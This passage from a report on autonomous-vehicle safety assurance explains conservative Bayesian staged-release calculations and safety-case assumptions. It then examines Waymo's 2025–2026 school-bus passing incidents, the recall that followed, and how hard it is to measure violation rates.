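2. The regulator sets the confidence it requires that the next stage will pass without a mishap, such as 95%.
3. The cars drive for a while without a mishap.
4. The next stage may contain up to k times as much driving as all the stages so far, where k depends on the two confidence levels.
5. If the next stage is also clean, the assessor adds it to the record and repeats the calculation.

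Like other forms of conservative Bayesian inference, the method assumes the worst about everything the assessor has not stated. The confidence that the next stage will be clean is the lowest value, for any x between 0 and 1, of:

(P + (1 − P) xᵏ⁺¹) / (P + (1 − P) x)

Here x is the chance that a fault, if there is one, would have stayed hidden so far. With P at 92% and k at 5, the lowest value is about 95%, which occurs when x is about 0.69. The worst case is therefore a fault that would probably have stayed hidden so far but has an 84% chance of appearing in the next stage.

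| Prior confidence that the car has no fault | Driving allowed in the next stage, compared with all driving so far | Length of the next stage if the fleet grows steadily, compared with the time so far |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times | 0.1 times |
| 72% | 0.5 times | 0.2 times |
| 82% | 1 times | 0.4 times |
| 92% | 5 times | 1.5 times |

The periods in the last column are shorter because a larger fleet uses up its allowed driving sooner. With k at 5, a fleet that has grown steadily for five years without a mishap is covered for another 7.2 years. If the factory then quadruples its output, this falls to 4.5 years.

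Few people would be 92% sure that a robotaxi has no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues instead start from confidence that accidents are very rare. In their example, the decision maker is 80% sure that the rate is at most one accident per 100 million kilometres and wants 90% confidence that the next stage will be accident-free. The next stage can then include up to three times as much driving as all the accident-free stages before it (k = 3). One test car drives for the first month, three for the second and nine for the third, for a total of 13 car-months. The nine cars may then drive for another 39 car-months, or 4.3 months each. The approximation holds for only about the first 100 car-months, because after that even a car that meets the target has a noticeable chance of an accident.

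Close encounters reach that point much sooner. A single car that exactly meets θ has a 1% chance of a close encounter in its first 20 days, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars has one about every two days. A rule that allows none would soon ground a fleet even if it complies with θ. It makes more sense to apply the method to collisions with pedestrians in the early stages, and to judge close encounters by how many occur.

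As in the earlier Bayesian calculation, a single mishap destroys the confidence built up so far. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, since an accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be a strong warning about a car that should have fewer than one per 100 million kilometres. Software updates also interrupt the record, unless the maker can show that the new version is no less safe.

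### The safety case

For the crossing, the safety case would give the regulator the definition of a close encounter, the set of responses, θ, the verified bound, and the allowance for model failure. It would then list each assumption, the evidence for it, and the planned reaction if it proves false.

| Assumption | Evidence from driving | Reaction if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The road allows braking at 7 m/s² | Grip measured at every hard stop | The car slows until it can stop in the assumed distance |
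| The sensors detect people at the kerb | A separate sensor and human review of recordings | The maker withdraws the cars from the conditions where they miss people |
| Pedestrians move no faster than a stated speed | Speeds recorded at every crossing | The maker widens the set of responses and repeats the proof |
| The cars run the software that the maker verified | Release records | The maker repeats the proof before the next release |

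The right-hand column makes the case useful after release. Bishop and colleagues note that UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, requires the maker to update the safety case with evidence from operation. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, argue that if a failed development assumption led the maker to underestimate the risk, the maker must reassess and update the car. In severe cases, they say, this process can lead to grounding the fleet if the safety culture is good.

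The safety case should also specify in advance which events trigger each reaction, because a company that decides afterwards whether an event was serious has a financial reason to conclude that it wasn't.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. Nobody was hurt, but the events led to a recall and two federal investigations.

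Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that kept cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. In some cars that had stopped for a school bus, the software now calculated that the car was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour and then passed the bus. A change in a different part of the system had broken an assumption that held for the old software.

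| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation after media reports |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a software fix |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo passes a bus in Austin, Texas |
| 23 January | The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opens its own investigation |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the recall worked |

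Waymo believed that the fix made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), but Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November after the update. The incident in January had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped correctly and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A model of the crossing that covered only the car would not have included this failure, because the person checking the software made the error.

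Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that by November 2026, NHTSA had found that most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished its software fix. NHTSA's query covers 2,895 vehicles and is not a finding that the fix failed. Waymo says it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

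Counts of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses vary by source. Waymo's recall report lists 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025, all linked to the same fault. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had recorded 24 violations by January. Atlanta's schools recorded six. Bot Mutiny found eight citations in NHTSA's latest filing, in which the total number of incidents is confidential. The counts differ partly because the sources count different things, since a bus camera can record a violation that never leads to a citation.

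None of these sources gives the number of stopped buses the cars encountered, so nobody outside Waymo can calculate a violation rate. If, for example, the cars in Austin encountered 50 stopped buses on each of 80 school days, the 24 violations would be a rate of 6 per 1,000 encounters. If they encountered 500 a day, the rate would be 0.6 per 1,000. To enforce a limit on probability, a regulator needs the number of encounters as well as the number of violations.

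Small counts also make it hard to tell whether a fix has worked. Twelve citations in seven weeks is about one every four days, so a week without a citation would happen about one time in five even if the fix had changed nothing. It takes about 13 days without a citation to reach 95% confidence that the rate has fallen at all, and far longer to show that it has fallen to an acceptable level.

Many of these events might not count as close encounters under a limit on distance or braking, because a car can pass a bus illegally with no child near its path. In a more serious case, a student was still in the road, according to a letter from the Austin district quoted by Michigan Public (2025). The events mattered because children crossing from a school bus rely on traffic to stop. If a maker had defined close encounters only by distance, its count could have stayed low while this danger grew.

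Regulators and Waymo both acted as though matching ordinary drivers was not enough around children. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses and still decided on the recall.

A regulator could respond by adding a separate limit for this event, counted per stopped bus. If the limit were one violation per 1,000 stopped buses, the cars would have to encounter 3,000 stopped buses without a violation to show that they met it, which would take 60 school days at 50 buses a day. The regulator would also have to decide where the cars may drive in the meantime. Schools in Austin and Atlanta asked Waymo not to offer rides at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Education Week (2026). Waymo has narrowed its operating domain in response to other hazards while working on permanent fixes. In 2026, it restricted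 freeway driving because of the construction-zone incidents and tightened its weather limits after a fault that could send cars into flooded roads, according to NHTSA recall notices.
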